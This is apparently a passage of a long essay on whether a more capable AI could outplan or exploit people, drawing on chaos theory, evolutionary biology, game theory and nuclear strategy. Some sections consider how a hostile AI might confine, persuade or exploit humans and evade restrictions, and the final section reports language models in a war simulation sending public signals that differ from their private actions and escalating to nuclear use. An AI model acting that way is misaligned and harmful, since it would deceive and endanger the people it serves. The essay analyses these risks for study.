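AI Impacts replies that the figures would look the same if leaders needed other qualities, such as charisma, and had to trade some intelligence for them. Good rules of thumb for a chaotic situation are also hard to find, so reaching the limit may still take a lot of skill. It thinks the argument shows that the advantage is smaller than one might expect, but not that it is close to zero, and it doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay added that an AI would need only one long-range plan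 to work.

The argument is strongest for plans that nobody can revise. A company choosing a site for a dam has to rely on a fifty-year rainfall forecast, because it can't move the dam later. An umbrella seller can check the weather every morning and change its orders, so it can operate for fifty years using only short forecasts. An agent seeking power would presumably also revise its plans wherever it could.

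An agent can gain an advantage by forecasting better than its opponent, even if its forecasts are poor in absolute terms. If one army can predict the weather seven days ahead and its enemy only three, it can attack just before a storm that the enemy doesn't expect. Neither army can predict next month's weather, but that doesn't help the one with the shorter forecast.

### Control without prediction

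*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also prove that humans can't achieve much. We have never been able to forecast the weather a month ahead, yet we grow food and fly across oceans. An agent can often make a chaotic system predictable by altering it. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, can swing chaotically, but rapid vibration will hold it upright.

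In a discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter argues that chaos can make a system easier to steer, because an agent that knows the system well enough can direct it with tiny pushes. Another replies that the agent has to keep pushing, because any small error will soon grow and undo its work. Other agents can also push back, and if they respond quickly and base some decisions on good random numbers, a distant agent will find it very hard to steer them. This reply seems right about subtle influence from afar. It is less reassuring about an agent that stays nearby and can correct its mistakes, as a driver corrects for gusts of wind without forecasting them.

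The simplest way to control something unpredictable is to limit what it can do. A farmer can't predict where in a field his bull will stand tomorrow, but he knows it will be inside the fence, whatever the bull intends. According to Heninger, good pinball players do something similar. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that brings it back, and keep it away from the disks, where its path is chaotic. A commenter on *You can’t predict a game of pinball* says that control usually works this way, and that it is foolish to get into a situation that takes genius to handle.

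A more capable agent could do the same to people. If it controlled the banks, it could freeze someone's account without knowing what they planned to buy. But building a fence takes wood, land and time, and a newcomer without resources can't confine people who already control those resources. People can also confine an AI whose plans they don't understand, for example by keeping it off the internet, but a more capable AI is more likely to find gaps in the restrictions.

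### Should people try to be less predictable?

Some people who write about AI suggest that humans should deliberately become more eccentric. A hostile AI would need only one persuasive message if everyone thought alike, but it would have to persuade people with odd and sometimes contradictory beliefs one at a time.

Variety makes a population harder to defeat all at once, much as a mixed field of crops is harder for a single disease to destroy. But people can differ without being irrational, and an eccentric with fixed habits is as easy to exploit as anyone else. Having to persuade people one at a time is also less of an obstacle for a program that can hold a million conversations at once. Someone with contradictory beliefs may even be easy to recruit, because almost any argument will fit something they already believe.

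Unpredictability would also make it harder for people to work together. The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a rough measure of the loss. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Against a partner who tosses a coin each time, cooperating earns 1.5 points on average and defecting earns 3. Since the coin-tosser's later choices don't depend on how others treat him, they have no reason to cooperate with him. If they defect, he averages half a point per round, while two reliable cooperators would get 3 each.

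*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments of this game between language models and simple programs, in which successful strategies multiplied after each phase. One program chose at random. In the three tournaments with the longest matches where the researchers didn't keep putting it back, it died out before the end of the fifth and last phase. When each match had a 25% chance of ending after every round, the random program survived, but so did nearly everything else.

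People facing a more capable opponent would need each other's help more than usual. The Uber and Lyft drivers in Elkus's essay could trick the companies' software into raising fares only because each driver could count on the others to join in. It therefore makes sense for people to stay reliable to their allies while being unpredictable to the opponent. For example, guards can choose their patrol route by drawing lots in secret and still turn up on time for the shift.

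## When natural selection favours choices that look irrational

If biased behaviour is easy to exploit, why do people and other animals show so much of it? The usual explanation is that natural selection favoured whatever behaviour produced surviving offspring in past environments. Consistent choices and true beliefs spread only if they helped animals leave more surviving offspring.

Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a natural beach at night that is the sea, but beside a lit road it may be the road. Houston, McNamara and Steer, in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, point out that several rules may work well where they evolved but perform differently in a new environment, such as a laboratory, where some may do very badly.

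### Errors with unequal costs

Suppose an antelope hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away costs energy whether or not the lion exists, while staying put costs nothing unless it does. Let *C*ᵣ be the cost of running, *C*ₗ the cost of staying when there is a lion, and *p* the chance that there is one. If running gives complete protection, the antelope does better to run whenever *C*ᵣ is less than *pC*ₗ, or

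*p* > *C*ᵣ/*C*ₗ.

In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) imagines an antelope that uses 100 calories to run from a lion, whereas an attack would do harm equivalent to 10,000 calories. The antelope should then run from any noise with more than a 1% chance of being a lion. Nesse concludes that 99% of its responses will be false alarms, but that is true only of noises right at the threshold. If the noises that make it run have a 5% chance of being a lion on average, 95% of the alarms are false, which is still nearly all of them. He explains anxiety, coughing and vomiting in the same way, as responses that do little harm themselves and protect against rare but very harmful dangers.

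The psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle applied this reasoning to beliefs in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006). For instance, people tend to judge an approaching sound to be closer than it is, which gives them extra time to get out of the way. According to error management theory, which Haselton and David Buss had named earlier, evolution favoured biases that make the less harmful mistake more common.

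But preferring the less harmful mistake doesn't require a false belief. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) describes a gamble with a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $1. Somebody who knows these odds should accept, since the gamble is worth about $99 on average, even though they will almost certainly lose a dollar. Similarly, the antelope can know that the noise is probably the wind and still be right to run.

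Efferson and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants made the less serious kind of error more often when the other kind had worse consequences. A prompt intended to trigger a supposed evolved bias towards seeing intentions behind events had no detectable effect. One failed prompt is weak evidence against evolved biases in general, but it suggests that ordinary incentives can explain much of what looks like bias.

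An opponent that can make noises can exploit the antelope's rule. If one noise in 50 comes from a lion, that is above the 1% threshold and the antelope should run from them all. If the opponent adds two fake noises for every ordinary one, only one in 150 comes from a lion, so the antelope should ignore them all. The opponent can then attack. Burglars have used the same trick on shops, setting off the alarm night after night until the owner stops responding.

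### Choices that go round in a circle

Choices that run in a circle, which economists call intransitive, can still get an animal as much food as possible. Suppose a squirrel has ten minutes left before dark and can find two of these three foods:

| Food | Time to eat it | Energy | If the squirrel leaves it for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuts | 5 minutes | 10 | Still there |
| Roots | 6 minutes | 9 | Still there |
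| Berries | 5 minutes | 8 | Birds will have taken them |

Given nuts and roots, the squirrel has time for only one, so it chooses the nuts. Given roots and berries, it chooses the roots for the same reason. Given nuts and berries, it has time for both if it eats the berries before the birds arrive, so it starts with the berries and gets 18 units of energy instead of 10. An observer who recorded only the first choice would conclude that the squirrel prefers nuts to roots, roots to berries and berries to nuts.

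McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, proved a more general result for an animal that maximises its long-run rate of food gain. As the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* explains, their model assumes that the options available now are a sign of what will be available soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to deal with than the others. The university compares the animal to a developer who renovates one house at a time. If only houses A and B are for sale, B may be the better purchase, but a third house on the market can make A better, even if the developer isn't going to buy the third house now.

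An option can also be useful as insurance. A hungry bird might avoid a rich but unreliable feeding site unless there is a poor but dependable one nearby to fall back on. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that insurance against a run of bad luck can lead an animal that maximises its reproductive success to make intransitive choices.

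Some choices in the laboratory also look inconsistent only because the animal's hunger has changed. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* reports experiments in which adding an inferior option changed which of the other options starlings chose, but only when the extra option had altered how well fed the birds were.

Hunger can also guide an animal well without much thought. *Trust your gut* simulated animals whose food was sometimes plentiful and sometimes scarce. Those that judged the conditions only from their own energy reserves survived almost as well as those that made the best possible use of all their experience. A bigger brain needs more energy, so the cruder method may well be the better one.

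None of these choices is irrational. They look inconsistent because the observer has described the options too narrowly, as "berries" when the squirrel is choosing "berries now and nuts later". An opponent could exploit circular preferences. Someone who will always pay a penny to swap roots for nuts, nuts for berries and berries for roots could keep trading until their money runs out. The squirrel would fall for this only if it kept using its evening rule in a market where the berries weren't about to disappear.

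### Overconfidence

Overconfidence is harder to defend, since it is a false belief by definition. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, nevertheless built a model in which it usually spreads if the prize is large enough. Two individuals can each claim a resource worth *r*. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each pays a cost *c*, and the stronger one takes the resource. An individual's average gain is

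*p*₁(*r* − *c*) − *p*₂*c* + *p*₃*r*,

where *p*₁ is its chance of winning a fight, *p*₂ of losing one, and *p*₃ of taking the resource unopposed. Each individual misjudges its rival's strength by a random error and claims the resource if it thinks itself the stronger. Overconfident individuals also add a fixed amount to their own strength, and underconfident ones subtract it.

In the simplest version, all errors are the same size but can go in either direction. If the prize is worth more than 1.5 times the cost of fighting, the population ends up entirely overconfident. If the ratio of prize to cost is between a third and 1.5, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, or everyone can be accurate if the errors are small enough. Below a third, underconfidence can take over. When errors follow a bell curve, overconfidence wins above a ratio of about 0.7 and underconfidence wins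 below it, so accurate individuals last only if the ratio is exactly at that threshold. The winning bias is larger when individuals are less certain about their rivals.

Overconfidence helps in the model because rivals sometimes give way. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and a fight does 5 worth of damage even to the winner. The rival has a 30% chance of giving way, a 20% chance of fighting and losing, and a 50% chance of fighting and winning. Claiming the prize is then worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × (10 − 5) − 0.5 × 5, or 1.5 on average. An individual that judges strength accurately would see that the rival is probably stronger and stay away, while an overconfident one might claim the prize and gain on average.

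But an accurate individual who did this sum would claim the prize too. The model compares overconfident individuals with accurate ones that follow a poor rule, so it doesn't show that a false belief beats a true belief with good decisions. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) object to such explanations partly because they neglect the difference between biased beliefs, which can be optimal, and biased behaviour, which can't. Johnson and Fowler accept that their overconfident individuals behave as if they had calculated the value of a risky choice. They suggest that evolution may have favoured overconfidence because it leads to the same decisions using fewer resources.

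*Overestimating Resource Value and Its Effects on Fighting Decisions* reports a similar result for another false belief. Its simulations began with seven strategies in equal numbers, and in all 360 scenarios a strategy that overestimated the value of food took over. In 269 scenarios the winning strategy always overestimated it, and in the other 91 it did so only when hungry. Because the strategies began in equal numbers, the result doesn't show that either winning strategy could spread from a few individuals in a population that values food accurately.

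Whether any of this explains human overconfidence is uncertain. Johnson and Fowler have to assume that prizes were usually large compared with the losses from fighting during human evolution, and nobody has measured that ratio. *Overconfidence is universal?* points out that the same model produces underconfidence under other conditions, and reports that overconfidence varies by task and across four populations. The philosopher Jefferson argues that the evidence also counts against error management as an explanation of unrealistic optimism.

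The biologist Robert Trivers has a rival theory that people deceive themselves to deceive others more convincingly. Dawson and de Meza, in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, object that this doesn't explain why anyone believes a sincere boast when self-deception is so common. The University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident* describes their alternative, in which confidence is a credible sign of quality because it is hard to keep up. Loss aversion, disliking a loss more than one likes an equal gain, then stops confident people from taking fatal risks. In Johnson and Fowler's model, confidence has no such effect on other people because rivals can't detect each other's confidence.

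Overconfidence does badly against a rival that is both stronger and a better judge of strength. Such a rival never gives way by mistake, so every claim against it leads to a lost fight and a payoff of −*c*. Johnson and Fowler predict that, when the prize is large enough, people will be most overconfident where they are most uncertain, and their examples include new and untested enemies. A more capable agent that nobody had faced before would be such an enemy.

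### Noise and exploration

Random mistakes sometimes lead to discoveries. A walker in thick fog who wants to reach the highest point but only ever steps uphill will stop at the top of the first small hill, while one who sometimes stumbles downhill may end up on a bigger one. Some sceptics about the danger of AI have suggested that the human brain benefits in this way, because its noisiness distracts us from the obvious line of enquiry and so helps us find things nobody was looking for.

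Exploration can be worth a short-term loss. Suppose a woman catches 5 fish a day at her usual spot. Testing a new spot takes a day on which she catches nothing, and the new spot has a one in ten chance of yielding 8 fish a day from then on. With 100 days of fishing left, she loses 5 fish by testing and gains 0.1 × 3 × 99, or about 30, on average. With 10 days left she gains fewer than 3, so she should stay where she is. A planner can do this sum and explore only when the expected gain exceeds the loss, whereas a person who gets distracted at random will sometimes explore when too few days are left to make up the loss.

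The standard reply to the sceptics is that a designed agent can add noise wherever it helps. If people can work out that noise is useful, a more capable agent can too, and it can test how much to use. Programmers commonly train game-playing programs by making them choose a random move every so often, and they can turn the randomness off for a serious match, which is harder for people to do with their own distractions. The human brain's noise may be of an especially useful kind, but the sceptics would need evidence for that.

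Randomness can also spread because it protects a family line from disasters that strike everyone at once. Suppose three years in four are dry and the rest are wet. Only birds nesting by a stream raise young in dry years, and only birds nesting on a hill do in wet ones. Each bird has the best chance of raising young by the stream, but a line whose members all nest there dies out in the first wet year. If a share *f* nest by the stream and each successful bird leaves three surviving young, the line multiplies by 3*f* in a dry year and by 3(1 − *f*) in a wet one. The line grows fastest in the long run when *f* is three quarters, multiplying by about 1.7 a year.

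Birds that randomly choose the stream three times in four are showing what psychologists call probability matching. People do it too when guessing which of two lights will flash, although they would be right more often if they always guessed the more common one. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* derives this habit from risks that affect a whole generation at once. The habit benefits the family line but doesn't help an individual bird raise young this year.

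### Imitation against an all-knowing opponent

The evolutionary models above mostly pit simple rules against other simple rules. In *Unbeatable Imitation*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) asked whether any simple rule could hold out against a perfect reasoner. In an earlier experiment, they had noticed that people playing a market game easily beat every computer program except one, which just copied whoever had done best in the previous round.

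Their theorem is about games that two players repeat for ever, with the same actions and payoffs available to both. The imitator switches to the opponent's last action if it earned strictly more than his own, and otherwise repeats himself. The opponent knows this rule and the imitator's first move, never makes a mistake, and wants only to get as far ahead of him as possible. If π(*x*, *y*) is the payoff from playing *x* against *y*, her lead from one round is

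Δ(*x*, *y*) = π(*x*, *y*) − π(*y*, *x*).

If the game has only two actions, she can get ahead at most once. Suppose she gains by playing *x* against *y*. The imitator then copies *x*, and to gain again she would need *y* to beat *x*, which is impossible because *x* beats *y*. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, she can defect once while the imitator cooperates, which puts her 5 points ahead. After that he always defects, so she can't extend her lead.

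Duersch and colleagues proved that in games with more actions, as long as the number is finite, her total lead can grow without limit if and only if the game contains a cycle like rock, paper, scissors, in which every action in some group loses to another action in the same group. Against an imitator who starts with rock, she plays paper, then scissors, then rock, and wins every round. Many standard models in economics have no such cycle, including models of arms races, bargaining, paying for public goods and competition between two firms. In several of these games, her total lead can never exceed what she could gain in a single round.

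This is a surprisingly strong result for such a simple rule, but an imitator can stay almost level with an opponent and still earn little. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In Duersch and colleagues' version, each gets 3 points if both swerve and nothing if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. An opponent who only wants to be ahead goes straight, the imitator copies her, and they crash in every later round. He stays only 3 points behind but earns nothing in those rounds. An opponent who wanted points for herself would keep swerving, and both would get 3 each round.

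The guarantee can also fail with three players. Duersch and colleagues give an example in which two sophisticated firms take turns exploiting an imitator. In one round, the two firms each produce a moderate amount at a good profit while the imitator produces nothing, so it copies them. In the next round, one sophisticated firm floods the market and pushes the price below cost, while the other produces nothing and so loses nothing. The imitator then copies the firm that produced nothing, and the two sophisticated firms share the market again. Rival firms might struggle to keep this up, but copies of one program that shared a goal could probably do so easily.

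A small change to the rule can be just as harmful. Suppose two shops sell the same product, and the imitator also copies the other shop's price when their profits are equal. Once his price has fallen to cost and neither shop makes a profit, the other shop's owner can raise her price, wait for him to copy it, and keep undercutting him until his price is back at cost. She can repeat this again and again.

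The most important limits on applying this to a conflict with a more capable agent are the assumptions that the imitator can use every action his opponent can and that he survives each round. A person can't copy a move that requires a machine only the opponent has, and one lost round may be enough to end a war.

Imitation doesn't preserve rules that harm their followers, either. Kuperman, Bárcenas and Kuperman (2019), in *Cipolla's game*, simulated 100,000 players who copied their most successful neighbour. A strategy that harmed the player and everyone nearby died out unless the researchers stopped its players from switching to another. Even so, simulations that started with many of these players often ended with more cooperators. The harmful players seem to have separated cooperators from those who would have exploited them, so their behaviour helped others but not themselves.

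### Investors who are wrong and get rich

In 1990, the economists Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann described a financial market in which traders with mistaken beliefs need not lose money, even though better-informed traders can profit from their mistakes. Some investors, whom they called noise traders, misjudge the future price of a risky asset by an amount that keeps changing. A rational investor who has to sell soon can't bet heavily against the noise traders, because their mistake may get bigger before it goes away.

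Noise traders who are, on average, moderately too optimistic hold more of the risky asset than rational investors do. They can therefore earn more on average, because they collect more of the reward for bearing risk, including the risk that their own changing moods create. They are still worse off by their own preferences when that risk is taken into account, and if they are much too optimistic, they pay so much for the asset that they earn less than rational investors.

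Overestimating the chances of winning a repeated bet can make a cautious investor richer. Suppose a bet at even odds wins 60% of the time. A cautious investor who knows this stakes 5% of her money each time, and her wealth grows by about 0.9% per bet in the long run. An equally cautious investor who overestimates his chances stakes 15%, and his wealth grows by about 1.9% per bet. After 200 bets, he will typically have more than seven times as much as she has. The stake that gives the fastest growth is 20%, so his mistake partly makes up for his caution. If he were so overconfident that he staked half his money each time, he would eventually lose nearly all of it.

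In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Lawrence Blume and David Easley reached the opposite conclusion for complete markets, where people can trade a contract on every possible outcome. If they are all equally patient and the economy's total wealth stays within fixed limits, anyone with accurate beliefs survives, and anyone whose beliefs stay wrong ends up with a negligible share of the wealth. Attitudes to risk make no difference in the long run because, unlike in the betting example, people choose how much to save and prices respond to their trades.

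In the simplest case, a mistaken trader's wealth shrinks relative to an accurate one's at an average rate of

*D* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

per period, where *p* is the true chance of an event and *q* is the chance that the mistaken trader gives it. If *p* is 60% and *q* is 70%, *D* is about 0.023. After 200 periods, a mistaken trader who started level will typically have about 1% as much as the accurate one. But a mistaken trader who is patient enough to save more can make up for an error of this size.

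Blume and Easley show that accurate traders need not win in incomplete markets, and real markets are incomplete. A better forecaster can also run out of money before its forecast comes true. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics, had borrowed heavily to bet that certain price gaps would close. In 1998 the gaps widened instead, and the fund lost about $4.6 billion in under four months. A more capable trader with enough capital or less debt could have waited.

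### Opponents that learn the rule

The antelope, the squirrel and the woman who tests a new fishing spot all act rationally, because their choices serve their goals given what they know. Overconfident individuals and noise traders hold false beliefs, but they gain by taking risks that an agent with accurate beliefs could also take. A false belief is therefore most useful to an agent that can't work out which risks are worth taking, and a more capable opponent can take the same risks without it.

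Some of the rules also hold up better than others against a rival, which can adapt to exploit them in a way that weather and food supplies can't. Reed warblers, for example, bring more food when the chicks in their nest beg more loudly and show more open beaks. This works well until a cuckoo lays an egg in the nest. The cuckoo chick pushes out the other eggs and then calls so fast that it sounds like a whole brood, and the warblers keep feeding it even when it is much bigger than they are.

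The cuckoo's trick took many generations to evolve, but a capable planner could look for such a weakness and exploit it the same day. People can also respond faster than warblers. A shopkeeper who realises before the burglary that somebody is setting off the alarm deliberately can put a camera on the door instead of ignoring the noise.

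## Appearing irrational to make a rival yield

A man who goes to court over a cheap strip of garden gains from his stubbornness only if other neighbours hear about it and leave his fence alone. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a side can often gain by visibly giving up its freedom to back down. The other side must then choose between yielding and an outcome that is bad for both. For instance, a house buyer who can prove that her bank won't lend her more than £300,000 may pay less than a richer buyer who could afford to pay more.

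This is commitment. It takes no great skill at prediction or planning, so it seems to offer something to the less capable side.

### Two drivers on one road

Cold War strategists often explained commitment with the game of chicken. In the version below, a crash is much worse for both drivers, Ann and Bob, than losing face. The first number in each cell is Ann's result and the second is Bob's.

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
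|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Ann goes straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose Ann thinks Bob will go straight with probability *q*. If she swerves, she loses 1 whenever he goes straight, so she gets −*q* on average. If she goes straight, she gets (1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 1 − 11*q*. Swerving is better when −*q* is greater than 1 − 11*q*, or when *q* is above 10%.

So Bob only has to persuade Ann that there is a large enough chance he will keep going. If she thinks there is a 15% chance that he is too drunk or too proud to swerve, her best choice is to swerve, and Bob can win by driving straight on even if he is sober. The worse the crash would be for her, the smaller that chance needs to be. If her loss from a crash is *c* instead of 10, she should swerve once *q* exceeds 1/*c*.

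The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described in *On Escalation* (1965) how a determined player might win at chicken. He gets into the car drunk, wears very dark glasses, and throws the steering wheel out of the window once he is going fast. Kahn added that this fails if the other driver isn't watching or does the same. If both throw away their steering wheels, neither can swerve and each loses 10.

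*Trumpian unpredictability remains foreign policy liability* (2017), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, points out that throwing away the wheel, though it looks crazy, makes the driver completely predictable. A mixed strategy, by contrast, works by hiding the next move. The post uses a real example from Schelling, that of the American garrison in Cold War Berlin. Its 7,000 soldiers could not have held the city, but an attack that killed them would have left Washington little choice but to fight.

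A driver who announced that he would toss a coin could also make Ann swerve, since 50% is well above 10%. He would win only half a point on average, because half the time he would swerve too. But he would risk less, since a mistake by Ann would lead to a crash only half the time. Schelling thought nuclear threats mostly had to work like this. Hardly anyone would believe a leader who promised to destroy his own country over a distant city, but people might believe that he was letting a crisis get out of control.

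### Anger that makes a threat believable

A bad temper can make a threat believable, as throwing away the steering wheel does in a game of chicken. The economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed in 1987 that emotions evolved partly as guarantees of threats and promises, and his fellow economist Robert Frank developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In one of Frank's examples, a man owns a $200 briefcase, and taking a thief to court would cost him $300 in lost earnings. A thief who knows that the owner acts only when it benefits him financially can safely steal it. If the owner is known to get furious and go to court anyway, the thief leaves the briefcase alone. The owner would lose money by carrying out his threat, but he seldom has to.

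Experiments with the ultimatum game support this. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Somebody who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people typically reject about half of offers below 20%. Most proposers offer 40% or 50%. Some of them are just being fair, but offers fall sharply when the other player can't refuse, so fear of an angry refusal evidently explains part of their generosity.

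Anger deters only if the rival can recognise it beforehand. Frank argued that blushes and facial expressions are hard to fake. He, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let students talk for half an hour before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and asked them to predict one another's choices. More than half of the players who were expected to defect did so, compared with about a quarter of all players. People can therefore read one another somewhat better than chance, though they make many mistakes.

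A real temper is also hard to suppress when it doesn't help. Someone who gets just as angry at a rival who missed the warning, or at one with an equally bad temper, ends up in the fight the anger was supposed to prevent.

### Nixon's secret alert

According to the madman theory, a leader gains in a crisis if rivals believe he is irrational, whether or not he is. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, set it out in a 1959 lecture called "The Political Uses of Madness". He argued that a blackmailer whose threat would be ruinous to carry out can still succeed if the victim thinks he is mad enough to do it. Ellsberg's main example was Hitler, who took territory in the 1930s from opponents who could have stopped him.

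Richard Nixon named the madman theory in 1968, when he told his adviser H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war. In October 1969, as president, he secretly put some American nuclear forces on alert. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, interpret the alert as a signal to Moscow and Hanoi.

If so, it was a poor signal. Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, explain that Nixon had to hide the alert from the American public and his allies, who would have objected. So the alert used forces that outsiders wouldn't notice, and these forces had little to do with a possible attack on Vietnam. Soviet officials later said they had noticed some American forces changing status but had no idea why. Moscow didn't change its policy on Vietnam. The alert also relaxed some safety rules, and a B-52 bomber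 carrying nuclear weapons nearly had an accident.

The generals who carried out the alert didn't know its purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* describes how some commanders resisted or ignored their orders, while others carried them out in ways that suited their own organisations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians with full access to the classified records could not definitively explain its purpose. Another theory is that Nixon wanted to discourage a Soviet attack on China. Soviet leaders had much less information about the alert than those historians did.

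Nixon did not get his message across to his opponent with the alert. The case therefore shows how hard it is to send this kind of message, but it isn't evidence of how an opponent would respond after receiving one.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev is a better test, because his opponents certainly heard his threats. In 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms over Berlin, and he made drunken threats of nuclear war. The British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, called him "a madman like Hitler capable of anything". But Nixon, then vice president, met him and decided that the red face and table-pounding were for show. The West stood firm and Khrushchev backed down. He tried again with John F. Kennedy in 1961, and ordered a test of the largest bomb ever built. By the time it exploded, he had settled for building a wall around West Berlin.

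The formula for chicken implies that the West should have given up one city to avoid even a tiny chance of nuclear war. The West didn't, which suggests that its leaders were also thinking about what Khrushchev would demand next.

Nixon's act may have benefited from conditions that no longer exist. Fortune (2026) argues that Soviet leaders were cautious men who feared a miscalculation, and that Nixon's apparent wildness stood out because the American government normally seemed orderly. Today people clip, leak and mock a president's threats as soon as he makes them, and constant threats become easy to ignore.

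### Leaders with a reputation for madness

A few famous failures don't prove much, since sane leaders' threats often fail too. *Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus, 2020) compared leaders with and without a reputation for madness, as measured by how news reports described them.

McManus first tested whether a reputation for madness deters attacks. Her data covered 62,384 cases, each pairing two leaders in one year, and in about 0.7% of them the first leader started a dispute involving military threats or force. Leaders with a slight reputation for madness were about 1.4 times as likely as others to be the target of such a dispute, and those with a strong reputation were several times as likely. The result for strong reputations remained when she changed the cut-offs, the news sources and the countries included, but the result for slight ones was no longer statistically significant in some of these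 checks.

She then looked at 759 disputes, in 42% of which the target answered with military threats or force of its own. She estimates that this figure would rise to nearly 60% for a typical dispute started by a leader with a strong reputation for madness. This second result is less reliable, because only about 14 of the disputes involved such a leader and the effect disappeared when she averaged reputations over five or ten years.

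Newspapers are also more likely to call a leader mad when he is already in conflict with their country. McManus used each leader's reputation from the previous year and controlled for recent disputes, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

One of McManus's results favours the weaker side. When the leader who started a dispute had less than about 40% of the two countries' combined military strength, a slight reputation for madness made the target less likely to fight back. She reported this in a correction, after finding an error in her data on relative military strength that had substantially affected this part of her results. The corrected evidence that the effect depends on relative strength is still weak by the usual statistical standards. These leaders were militarily weaker, which doesn't mean their opponents were better at predicting or planning.

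### Why a threat needs a promise

In a later talk, also called *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2025) explained why a strong reputation for madness can backfire. It makes a leader's threats more believable but his promises of peace less so, and a rival gains nothing by yielding to someone who will probably attack anyway.

Let *H* be the harm that a rival faces and *d* the cost of giving in. The threatener does the harm with probability *a* if the rival refuses and *b* if the rival gives in. Giving in is better only if *d* + *bH* is less than *aH*, or

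(*a* − *b*)*H* > *d*.

Suppose a gangster demands £1,000 from a shopkeeper and threatens £10,000 worth of damage. If he seems fairly sane, she might put the chance of damage at 20% if she refuses and 2% if she pays. Refusing then costs her £2,000 on average and paying costs £1,200, so she pays. If he seems completely mad, the chances might be 60% and 55%. Refusing then costs her £6,000 on average and paying costs £6,500, so she refuses and perhaps calls the police. The gangster would do best to seem slightly mad, so that she believes the threat but also trusts him to leave her alone once she has paid. McManus's result about slight reputations offers limited support for this.

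Hitler's success ended in roughly this way. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let him take part of Czechoslovakia after he said it was his last territorial demand in Europe. Six months later his army occupied Prague. Britain then promised to defend Poland and went to war when he invaded it. Whether or not British ministers thought him mad, they had learnt that giving in to him didn't bring peace.

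Seitz and Talmadge call this the assurance problem. They borrow McManus's distinction between a leader who seems mad about one issue and one who seems mad about everything, and cite her finding that American governments saw Muammar Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein as the second kind. The United States bombed Libya in 1986 and invaded Iraq in 2003. It was much stronger than either country, so it could attack them, an option most opponents of a madman wouldn't have.

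Seitz and Talmadge also apply the idea to Donald Trump, who withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 although Iran was complying with it. They argue that this gave Iran little reason to trust any later offer, and Iran gradually stopped complying. In *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (2025), they predict that his "strategic uncertainty" won't produce better deals in his second term either. His later threat to eradicate Iranian civilisation ended in a ceasefire that left the status of the Strait of Hormuz in doubt, according to The Bulwark's *'Madman Theory' Confronts a Real Madman*. The ceasefire might count as a success for the threat, but nobody can separate the threat's effect from that of the other pressures on Iran.

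Whether toughness works depends on whether the game is one of deterrence or escalation, a distinction the economist Sandeep Baliga draws in Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?* In a game of deterrence, such as chicken, a side that expects its rival to be tough backs down. In a game of escalation, a side that expects an attack would rather strike first, so a reputation for wildness causes a war that both sides wanted to avoid. Baliga mostly rejects the madman theory, and he points out that Schelling himself thought consistent behaviour was a better deterrent than unpredictability.

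### Language models as nuclear rivals

Simulations with AI players avoid one problem with the historical evidence, because researchers can read the reasoning the players produce before each move. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

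On every turn, both players assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next action. Each then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The players' actions took effect at the same time, so neither side could wait and react. Sometimes an accident made a nuclear-level action more extreme than the player intended, and only that player knew it was an accident.

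Threats mostly failed. The opponent reduced its violence after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and no model ever chose even a small concession.

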